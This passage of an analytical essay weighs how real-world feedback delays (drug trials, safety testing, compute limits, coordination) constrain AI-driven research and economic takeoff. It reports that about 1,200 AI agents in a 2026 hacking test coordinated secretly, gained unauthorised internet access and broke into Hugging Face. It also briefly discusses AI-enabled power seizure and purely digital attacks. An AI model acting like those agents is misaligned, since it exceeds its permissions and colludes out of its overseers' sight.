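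| AI products, obvious faults | Hours to days | Yes | Partly | Hours to days | 2–10 times, if AI monitors the first users |
| AI products, effects on users | Years | Yes | Not yet | Years | About 1, unless early signs prove reliable |

A single valid proxy could move a field far up this table, but validating one usually means comparing it with the final outcome at least once. Old records can sometimes provide that comparison, as they did for bone density. For midlife ageing treatments, researchers could learn which clocks best predict illness and death by testing them on stored blood from people whose health has been followed for decades. But to learn whether slowing a clock also delays illness and death, they need people who have taken a treatment that slows it, and they will have to follow the first such group for as long as those outcomes take to appear.

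## Do real-world delays slow AI research itself?

AI research has much shorter feedback delays than medicine or farming, because researchers can test most changes to an AI system by running software. If AI could do that research itself, its progress would not have to wait for patients to age or crops to ripen. Takeoff could then end before a drug trial that began in the same month had finished recruiting. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to train a model, test an idea at full scale, obtain more chips and learn how a model performs in real use.

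### The case for a software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps getting faster because AI improves AI software, even though the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the argument. Once AI can do everything that AI researchers do, a company can run a huge number of copies. The copies find ways to do the same work with less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies, which find further improvements. The main obstacle is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort.

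Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large this workforce could be. Their co-authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is enough to match the daily work of about 20 million human researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

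To see whether progress would accelerate, let *A* be the quality of AI software, and suppose that the number of effective researchers grows in proportion to it. Then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

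The estimate is shaky. For two of the three areas, the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down. A λ of 1.40 also implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but growth models usually cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months.

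The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would probably be slower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

Counting copies may also be misleading, because many mediocre researchers can't necessarily replace one excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The return to research has to exceed 1 for both, or progress eventually slows. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their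 uncertainty, an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. The model ignores limits on computing power for training and experiments, so the true chance may be lower.

### How long each round takes

These calculations treat progress as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, and training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth only 15 days, so a three-month training run would not fit into either. To keep that pace, a company would have to get more than one doubling from each run, shorten the runs, or keep improving a model it had already trained. More efficient training methods could shorten the runs, and developers can often improve a finished model by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these methods could achieve.

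In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for the length of one round of improvement, which is the feedback delay of AI research. It varies enormously. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Designing a better method of initial training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. The months needed for training are therefore probably harder to avoid.

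Some models of AI progress end in a singularity, meaning that capability becomes infinite within a finite time. Ord proves that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every generation takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount of capability.

In a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. If each doubling had to take at least three months, the first four would take 3.75 years and the rest would follow at four a year. There would be no singularity, but speeds would then rise 16-fold every year, with doublings eight times as frequent as at the start.

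A minimum generation time therefore doesn't prevent a fast takeoff. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2.

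When the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can keep making up for a fixed stock of chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, research output approaches a ceiling as researchers are added. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important in a laboratory, which then multiplies its researchers by 100 without adding chips. With an elasticity of 2, its output rises about 30-fold and would keep rising with more researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5, its output rises to slightly less than double the starting level, and no number of researchers could raise it above double.

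Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

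But leading models also grew, so a realistic test of a new idea needed more computing power each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version counting how many experiments near the scale of a leading model each company could afford. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

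The data are too weak to show which version is right. Based on one news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the second version. The first version is also fragile, since its estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

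An elasticity just below 1 may not start to slow research for a long time, though. In the laboratory example, a value of 0.89 caps output at roughly 300 times its original level.

The two versions differ on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Forethought suggests that better algorithms will reduce the compute each experiment needs. But the same algorithms also let companies train more powerful models on their chips. If the models used in experiments have to become more powerful at the same rate, a company can run no more experiments than before.

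Researchers would gain more by learning to predict large-scale results from small tests, much as a surrogate endpoint can shorten a drug trial. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many. Developers already extrapolate from very small runs, but Chan and colleagues warn that such runs may be a poor guide to what works in much larger models. The predictions would also have to keep improving, because a fixed advantage raises the ceiling only once.

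### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with plenty of chips, a company may not be able to use all its AI researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that in most growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

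Two things limit the speed of AI research. First, it has serial depth, meaning that some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones. During a training run, for example, each update to the model starts from the result of the last. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Second, researchers have to coordinate. A million researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating it, learn from each other's results and combine them.

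Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would the software Anthropic has developed to coordinate teams of AI agents. At any moment, the technology limits how many researchers can do useful work:

useful research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that current tools can coordinate)

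If a company can run 20 million AI researchers but coordinate only 200,000, an algorithm that lets it run 40 million adds nothing. The company first needs better coordination tools, and developing them is research with the same limits.

If the standard models would otherwise predict an explosion, the outcome depends on how quickly these tools improve.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result once AI has automated research |
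|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in available research effort | The explosion happens as the standard models predict |
| Slower than that, but faster than technology as a whole | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Past growth rates can't show which of these is most likely if, as Trammell thinks, a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. That could greatly raise the number of useful researchers, but probably only once.

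AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell notes that each AI copy may become more intelligent, and that copies will presumably not leave to found rival companies. Developers could make the copies' thinking more varied than that of human colleagues, although at present the copies think much more alike than human colleagues do. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

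Researchers could measure the limit directly. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could also examine past improvements to such a model. If the improvements work independently, people could have found them all at once, but if each works only in combination with earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence.

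### A simulated singularity within six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. In the simulation, which is calibrated to trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research, so the simulation covers more than a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. The result holds even if there are tasks that AI can't yet do, provided that AI takes them over quickly enough.

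Ord's proof means the simulated singularity can't happen if research rounds have a minimum length. But the minimum would matter most near the end, when the rounds would have to become extremely short, so the simulation could still be a fair guide to the earlier years. Trammell's objection could matter from the start, because 20 million researchers is far more than anyone has coordinated on one problem. If most of them duplicated each other's work, the six-year estimate would be too short, though nobody knows by how much.

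### How much AI speeds up research now

AI already does a large share of the work at leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These percentages don't directly measure how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law implies that research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest.

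So far, the feedback seems too weak to sustain an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress would accelerate on its own if each one-point rise in capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at around 9% since coding agents came out, based on how much engineers report that AI helps them. This estimate is rough and the gain has been growing, so it doesn't rule out an explosion in the near future.

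Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will take over the rest of the work. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its forecasters expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and that speedup is as hard to measure as the 9%.

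The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, runs a test that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate this trend to forecast that by mid-2028, AI could do research projects that take people several months. But the longest tasks in the test take a person 16 hours, so the forecast goes far beyond what METR has measured.

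### Feedback from real use

AI models improve fastest at tasks where software can check the answer, because they can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much of AI research is like this, since a program can measure whether a change made training faster. Chan and colleagues expect that progress in biology may depend more on slow and costly feedback from the real world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider an explosion in "narrow" capabilities, in which AI gets much better at improving AI but not equally good at other work. Slow medical feedback would not restrain such an explosion, but the resulting AI might still need long trials to learn which drugs are safe.

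Feedback from safety testing can also be slow, because some faults appear only when AI systems work for a long time or in large numbers. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed that they would work together.

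Running more copies of a model can reveal a rare fault sooner, just as adding patients to a drug trial can reveal a rare side effect. Extra copies don't shorten the wait if the fault appears only after a model has worked with the same people for three months. Testers could simulate those months at high speed, but they would have to know that the model behaves the same with simulated people as with real ones.

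Faster AI research makes this wait more of a problem. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much during a three-month test as it now does in two and a half years. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would also take away society's chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful AI before much more powerful systems arrive.

Slow safety tests delay AI research only if someone decides to wait for them. A company can use a newly trained model to help develop the next one almost immediately, before anyone knows how it behaves over months. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring adequate safety measures before development continues, or limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period.

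## Do these delays rule out rapid change in the wider world?

If AI takes over AI research, it could become far more capable than people in less time than a single drug trial takes. Forecasters disagree about how fast the rest of the world would change. Some expect most diseases to disappear within about a decade, while others expect AI's main effects to take several decades.

### A century of medicine in ten years

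The most hopeful of these forecasts is Amodei's "compressed 21st century," in which biology and medicine make as much progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives as people alone would have made in 50 to 100 years. By powerful AI, he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could prevent Alzheimer's disease, cut cancer by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

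The forecast rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests to him that skill is scarcer than laboratory time. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

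He is even open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. These views are consistent if the main limit is the length of each experiment, even though a thousand years of progress in ten years averages a hundred per year. Little would arrive in the first year, and then a great many parallel experiments would finish at about the same time.

Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the period without yet knowing it. The drug record suggests that this problem would also affect ordinary medicines, though less severely. Suppose AI multiplied the number of new drugs by ten, so that the FDA approved 2,220 in a decade instead of the 222 it approved from 2001 through 2010. Suppose also that development took the first five years and the approvals were spread evenly over the last five. At the pace that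 Downing and colleagues observed, about 680 of these drugs would have a safety event within ten years of approval, but only about 200 would have had one by the end of the decade.

Faster detection would help, but not enough to close the gap. If AI shortened these delays by 31%, as estimated earlier for harms that appear quickly, the number of drugs with a safety event by the end of the decade would rise to about 300. AI-designed drugs may also prove safer than those of the 2000s. The compressed century is therefore believable as a forecast of treatments in use if trials become short enough, but much of the evidence on their safety would arrive after the decade ended.

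The economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Dario Amodei does because he sees human failings, institutions and laws as greater constraints (*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Marginal Revolution, 2024). The record of drug withdrawals gives his view some support, because the typical three-year gap between the first report of a harm and withdrawal did not consistently shorten for drugs launched after 1960. But people could change these institutions, so past delays don't set a minimum for future ones.

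### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* that even superintelligent AI could not quickly cure ageing. Language and image models learned from billions of examples, but no comparable record exists of what happens inside human bodies, and Miller guesses that researchers have about 0.01% of the data they would need. Feedback would also be slower. Users can judge a picture in seconds, so developers can quickly improve the model that made it, but it may take decades to learn whether a treatment slows ageing and what else it does.

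Commenters replied that AI could gather the missing data by running trillions of experiments on tissue in small devices or by testing treatments on short-lived animals. Some genetically altered zebrafish, for example, develop cancer within two to four weeks. Miller answered that biology has no basic laws that would let anyone simulate a whole body, and that the first patients to receive such treatments would die in unexpected ways. One commenter accepted that slow experiments might be necessary but expected them to take a decade at most.

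On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster. But they argue that people run experiments carelessly when experiments are quick and easy to run. Software engineers try things constantly and fix what breaks. The designers of a space probe can't do that, so they fit it with as many instruments as they can and with general-purpose equipment they can control from Earth. To a very fast thinker, every experiment would seem as slow and precious as a space probe, so it would plan each one with similar care.

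Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest replacing one slow test with many quick, less reliable ones. Suppose nine quick tests for whether a drug is harmful are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. But quick tests are likely to miss the same slow harms. If all nine use young cells or young animals, for example, they may all miss a cancer that develops in old age, in which case nine tests are no better than one.

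Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple formula for how much better choices of experiment can help. Suppose that a share *r* of the available ideas would succeed if someone tested them. A researcher of intelligence β, between 0 and 1, picks a good idea with certainty in a share β of cases and otherwise picks at random. The chance that a test succeeds is then β + (1 − β)r. If β₁ belongs to a more intelligent researcher and β₂ to an ordinary one, the first makes progress faster by a factor of

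(β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r)

Suppose the first researcher always chooses correctly, so β₁ is 1, while the second has a β₂ of 0.1. If one idea in ten is good, the first researcher is 5.3 times as fast as the second. If good ideas are extremely rare, the advantage approaches ten times but never exceeds it, because nobody can do better than succeed with every test. Choosing better also doesn't shorten each test. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were 100 times as fast, though the two settings also differed in other ways.

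The limit of ten comes from setting β₂ at 0.1. At 0.001, the limit would be a thousand. Luuk also assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute.

Medicine has examples for both sides. Analysts validated bone density as a substitute for fractures using only old trial data, so existing records sometimes do contain the answer. The COVID-19 vaccines took 11 months, so Miller goes too far in claiming that nobody can rush human trials. But in 1965 nobody could have discovered the cancers in daughters of women who took DES by studying the published data, because nobody had yet linked records of the mothers' treatment to the daughters' later health. For harms that take decades to appear, Miller's argument about feedback is strong unless researchers find a way to predict them.

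### A century of technology in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought think it more likely than not that, in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, technology as a whole will advance as far as it otherwise would in a century. They call this "a century in a decade".

Forethought's argument starts with the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold, because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and each unit of computing power does ten times as much work. The forecast doesn't depend on this pace continuing. In Forethought's conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year, which still multiplies it by about ten million over ten years.

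To work out how much effort a century of progress would take, Forethought uses a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology ∝ S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. As in the models of AI research, the exponents account for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. Making progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as much effort, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. To sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must also grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. In total, effort must increase about 600-fold.

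Forethought rounds this up to 1,000, then multiplies by ten to allow for the slowdown from experiments and equipment, which gives 10,000. Ten million is still a thousand times larger.

The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because it assumes that more thinking can make up for delays that adding researchers can't shorten. A footnote in Forethought's paper gives a more pessimistic model, based on a suggestion by the economist Trammell. In this model, researchers start with the work they can most easily divide up, and eventually extra people have almost nothing useful to do except wait. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it.

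In this model, ten million times as much effort raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. Forethought concedes that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear". The result falls short of a century because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade and averages about 10.5%, or seven times the old rate. That would mean about 70 years of progress in a decade, and less once ideas get harder to find. Even so, a model designed to account for serial experiments still allows very rapid change.

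Forethought's main reply to the objection that experiments are slow is that the average across fields is what counts, even if medicine makes no progress. The drug record therefore can't refute the forecast. Whether the average is the right measure depends on how well progress in some fields can make up for a lack of progress in others.

### When the slowest tasks limit the economy

A weak link is a step in production that limits the whole because the other steps can't replace it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy full of them. Total output *Y* depends on the output of many tasks:

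Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, and any value below 1 makes every task essential. Suppose two tasks matter equally and AI raises the output of one 20-fold. The simple average of the two rises 10.5-fold, but at σ = 0.3, total output rises by only about a third.

If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of total spending, output would be multiplied by

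(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti assume that thinking work accounts for a third of the economy. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking work and other work (σ) is 0.3, doing all the thinking work infinitely well would raise output by slightly less than a fifth. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple, so the conclusion depends heavily on σ.

In the model, more output pays for more research, which lets machines take over more tasks and raises output further. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labour. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that weak links in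 this model delay explosive growth without necessarily preventing it. The numbers come from a preliminary draft, and the history behind them relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when each industry automated its tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites a figure of 13% by 2040 for the fastest scenario but predicts at least 30%. The main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about robots. They give examples of tasks likely to need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, after which human labour would no longer be the weak link. This prediction is based on AI's rapid progress at mental tasks, but progress at physical tasks may be slower.

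Another objection, from Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, is that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. That would make weak links disappear sooner, though Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest such changes than to build them into a model.

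This debate is mostly about how soon machines can do people's work, and a feedback delay is a different kind of weak link. A robot could do a nurse's job in a ten-year trial, but the trial would still take ten years. If AI and robots took over every human task, waits like this would be among the few limits left. But a wait holds up the economy only where people refuse to act until it ends. A manufacturer, for example, can install a new machine without knowing how it will perform in 2040.

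### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call this view "AI as normal technology" in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and from the slower change in people's and organisations' habits. Even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, they argue, products would still have to go through repeated rounds of use and correction. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

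Feedback is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis during testing but didn't help it spot new cases. They also argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let developers rapidly expand experiments on people to improve AI.

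The record of approved drugs supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about dangerous uses, since even the first official safety action typically came years after approval, but it doesn't support a delay of decades everywhere. Epic's mistake involved no slow biological process, and a careful reviewer, human or AI, could have found it by reading the list of inputs. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, as they point out, but Waymo's total driverless mileage then grew 38-fold in less than three years. Adoption can be rapid after slow learning, once a product is reliable enough.

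Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those numbers come from a time when the models were much weaker, so they are poor evidence about how fast organisations would adopt AI that could do whole jobs.

### Estimating one technology at a time

These forecasts are hard to compare because one is about medicine, another about technology as a whole and a third about economic output. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that a research gap underlies the disagreement: researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how long AI of a given ability would take to develop a particular technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists insufficient data on real-world constraints among the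 main gaps in the evidence.

Epoch AI proposes that researchers define a technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI, including how many copies exist, how fast they run and what physical tools they control, and then estimate the time or resources needed. Epoch AI could name only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robots and found that it could double in size within weeks. Older work suggests that the approach can succeed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful cases.

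Data on feedback delays could provide much of what is needed to estimate how soon AI could deliver new medical treatments. For example, if AI did all the thinking and paperwork for a new osteoporosis drug instantly but couldn't make bodies respond faster, early trials might take a year, recruitment three months, a trial of bone density two years and the FDA's review two months. Approval would then come about three and a half years after the first human dose. Data on ten years of use would take more than eleven years from that dose, even if the AI were a thousand times more intelligent. Estimates for a weapon or a power plant would be quite different because they wouldn't include ten years of following patients.

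### Acting before the evidence arrives

A feedback delay limits how soon people can know that something is safe or effective, but it doesn't stop them from acting without that knowledge. Doctors prescribed DES to pregnant women for three decades before anyone knew what it did to their daughters. Delays therefore limit validated progress, meaning new technology whose effects people have checked well enough to rely on. They limit action only when people choose to wait or have to.

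People can build and use a weapon before they know its long-term effects. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and three weeks later it dropped one of a different design on Hiroshima without ever having tested that design in a full explosion. Researchers have followed survivors since 1950 to learn how radiation affects health over a lifetime, but nobody needed those results to build or use the bomb. Similarly, people trying to seize power with AI would need to know whether their plan would work over days or weeks, but they wouldn't need to know whether it would be good for anyone in twenty years.

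Experiments could still slow an attacker who needed a new physical technology. Luuk distinguishes this case from two faster ones. In the first, a system that can cause a catastrophe already exists, so the AI only has to gain control of it. In the second, the attack is purely digital, so the AI can test and improve it quickly without physical experiments.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links can slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. People have to improve nearly every link in a chain to get the full benefit, but breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

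Under the formula for weak links, disrupting one task can lower output far more than improving it can raise output. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and σ is 0.3. Making one task infinitely productive raises total output by less than 5%, while cutting that task's output by 90% lowers the total by about 74% if nobody can move workers or machines to repair the damage. Jones can therefore expect modest growth and still take catastrophic risks seriously. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

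Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that risks, like benefits, come mainly from putting AI to use, which happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This is reassuring about accidents in hospitals or power stations, where regulators can insist on testing, but less so about attacks, because attackers can use AI without a regulator's approval.

Slow feedback can also make rapid change more dangerous, because people have less time to learn from mistakes. Forethought imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The United States would have dropped the bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

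### Which claims the drug record can test

The studies of approved drugs measure how long people took to find and act on harms in medicine, mostly before today's AI existed. They are good evidence about some of these claims but almost irrelevant to others.

| Claim | What the drug record implies |
|---|---|
| AI could bring decades' worth of new treatments into use within ten years | It can't rule this out, because harms that appear after approval don't stop approval. The length of trials matters more. |
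| People would know the long-term safety of those treatments within the same ten years | This is very unlikely, unless researchers learn to predict slow harms reliably. |
| High-stakes uses of technology get slow feedback | It supports this for drugs, but much less for faults that show up at once. |
| Technology as a whole could advance a century in a decade | It has little bearing, since the forecast allows for no progress in medicine. |
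| The economy could grow by 10% or 30% a year by 2040 | It has almost none, since the dispute is mainly about robots and how easily one task can replace another. |
| AI could quickly help someone build a weapon or seize power | It has none, because neither requires long-term safety data. |

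## How can AI-designed treatments be released before their long-term effects are known?

Regulators approve every new drug before anyone knows its long-term effects. AI could make this a bigger problem by multiplying the number of new drugs. If doctors and regulators still take as long to discover harms as they do now, more drugs with undiscovered harms will be in use at once.

### How many drugs would have undiscovered problems?

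Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives a rough estimate. The average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays:

stock = arrival rate × waiting time

If 20 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, the shop contains ten customers on average. For drugs, the arrivals are approvals of drugs with a hidden problem, and the waiting time is how long the problem stays hidden. The FDA approved about 22 new drugs a year from 2001 through 2010. Downing and colleagues found that 32% of them later had a safety event, the first after a median of 4.2 years, so

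22 × 0.32 × 4.2 ≈ 30

At any time, then, about 30 drugs on the US market had a problem that would later lead to a warning or withdrawal. Ten times as many approvals would eventually raise the number to about 300. In the first year, about 70 affected drugs would enter the market and 7 would receive a warning or be withdrawn, bringing the total to roughly 90.

Little's law uses the mean waiting time, but 4.2 years is a median. A few very long delays usually pull the mean above the median, and a mean of five years would raise the estimate from 30 drugs to 35. Harms that nobody has discovered yet would also raise the estimate, while harms that doctors knew about before the official response would lower it.

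AI-designed drugs may also be safer than those of the 2000s, and the table shows how much that would help. The 2.9-year delay assumes that AI shortens detection by 31%, the earlier estimate for harms that appear quickly.

| Approvals a year | Share with a later problem | Years to discovery | Drugs with an undiscovered problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 32% | 4.2 | 30 |
| 220 | 32% | 4.2 | 300 |
| 220 | 16% | 4.2 | 150 |
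| 220 | 16% | 2.9 | 100 |
| 220 | 3.2% | 4.2 | 30 |

To keep the number at 30, AI would have to make new drugs ten times as safe by avoiding harms that today's tests miss.

The waiting time could also get longer. If ten new drugs for the same disease evenly split the patients who would once have taken a single drug, each has a tenth as many users, and reports of a rare harm arrive a tenth as fast. In the earlier example of a drug that harms 1 in 10,000 of its 100,000 new users a year, the regulator received the third report after three years. With 10,000 new users a year, it would take 30 years. This slowdown wouldn't happen with drugs for diseases that currently have no treatment, since those drugs would bring in new patients.

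More drugs also mean more possible interactions. A set of *n* drugs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 drugs make 499,500 pairs and 2,000 make almost two million. Most pairs will never occur in the same patient, but a patient who takes ten medicines has 45 pairs, and companies test few combinations before approval. An overlooked pair can kill, as happened when patients took the antiviral sorivudine with a particular cancer drug.

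### What waiting costs

Patients also die while regulators wait for evidence. Streptokinase dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. In 1992, Lau, Antman and colleagues pooled its trials in the order they finished and found that the eight trials completed by 1973, with 2,432 patients, together showed that it saved lives. Researchers then enrolled another 34,542 patients in 25 more trials, which barely changed the estimated benefit. The FDA did not approve intravenous streptokinase for heart attacks until the late 1980s.

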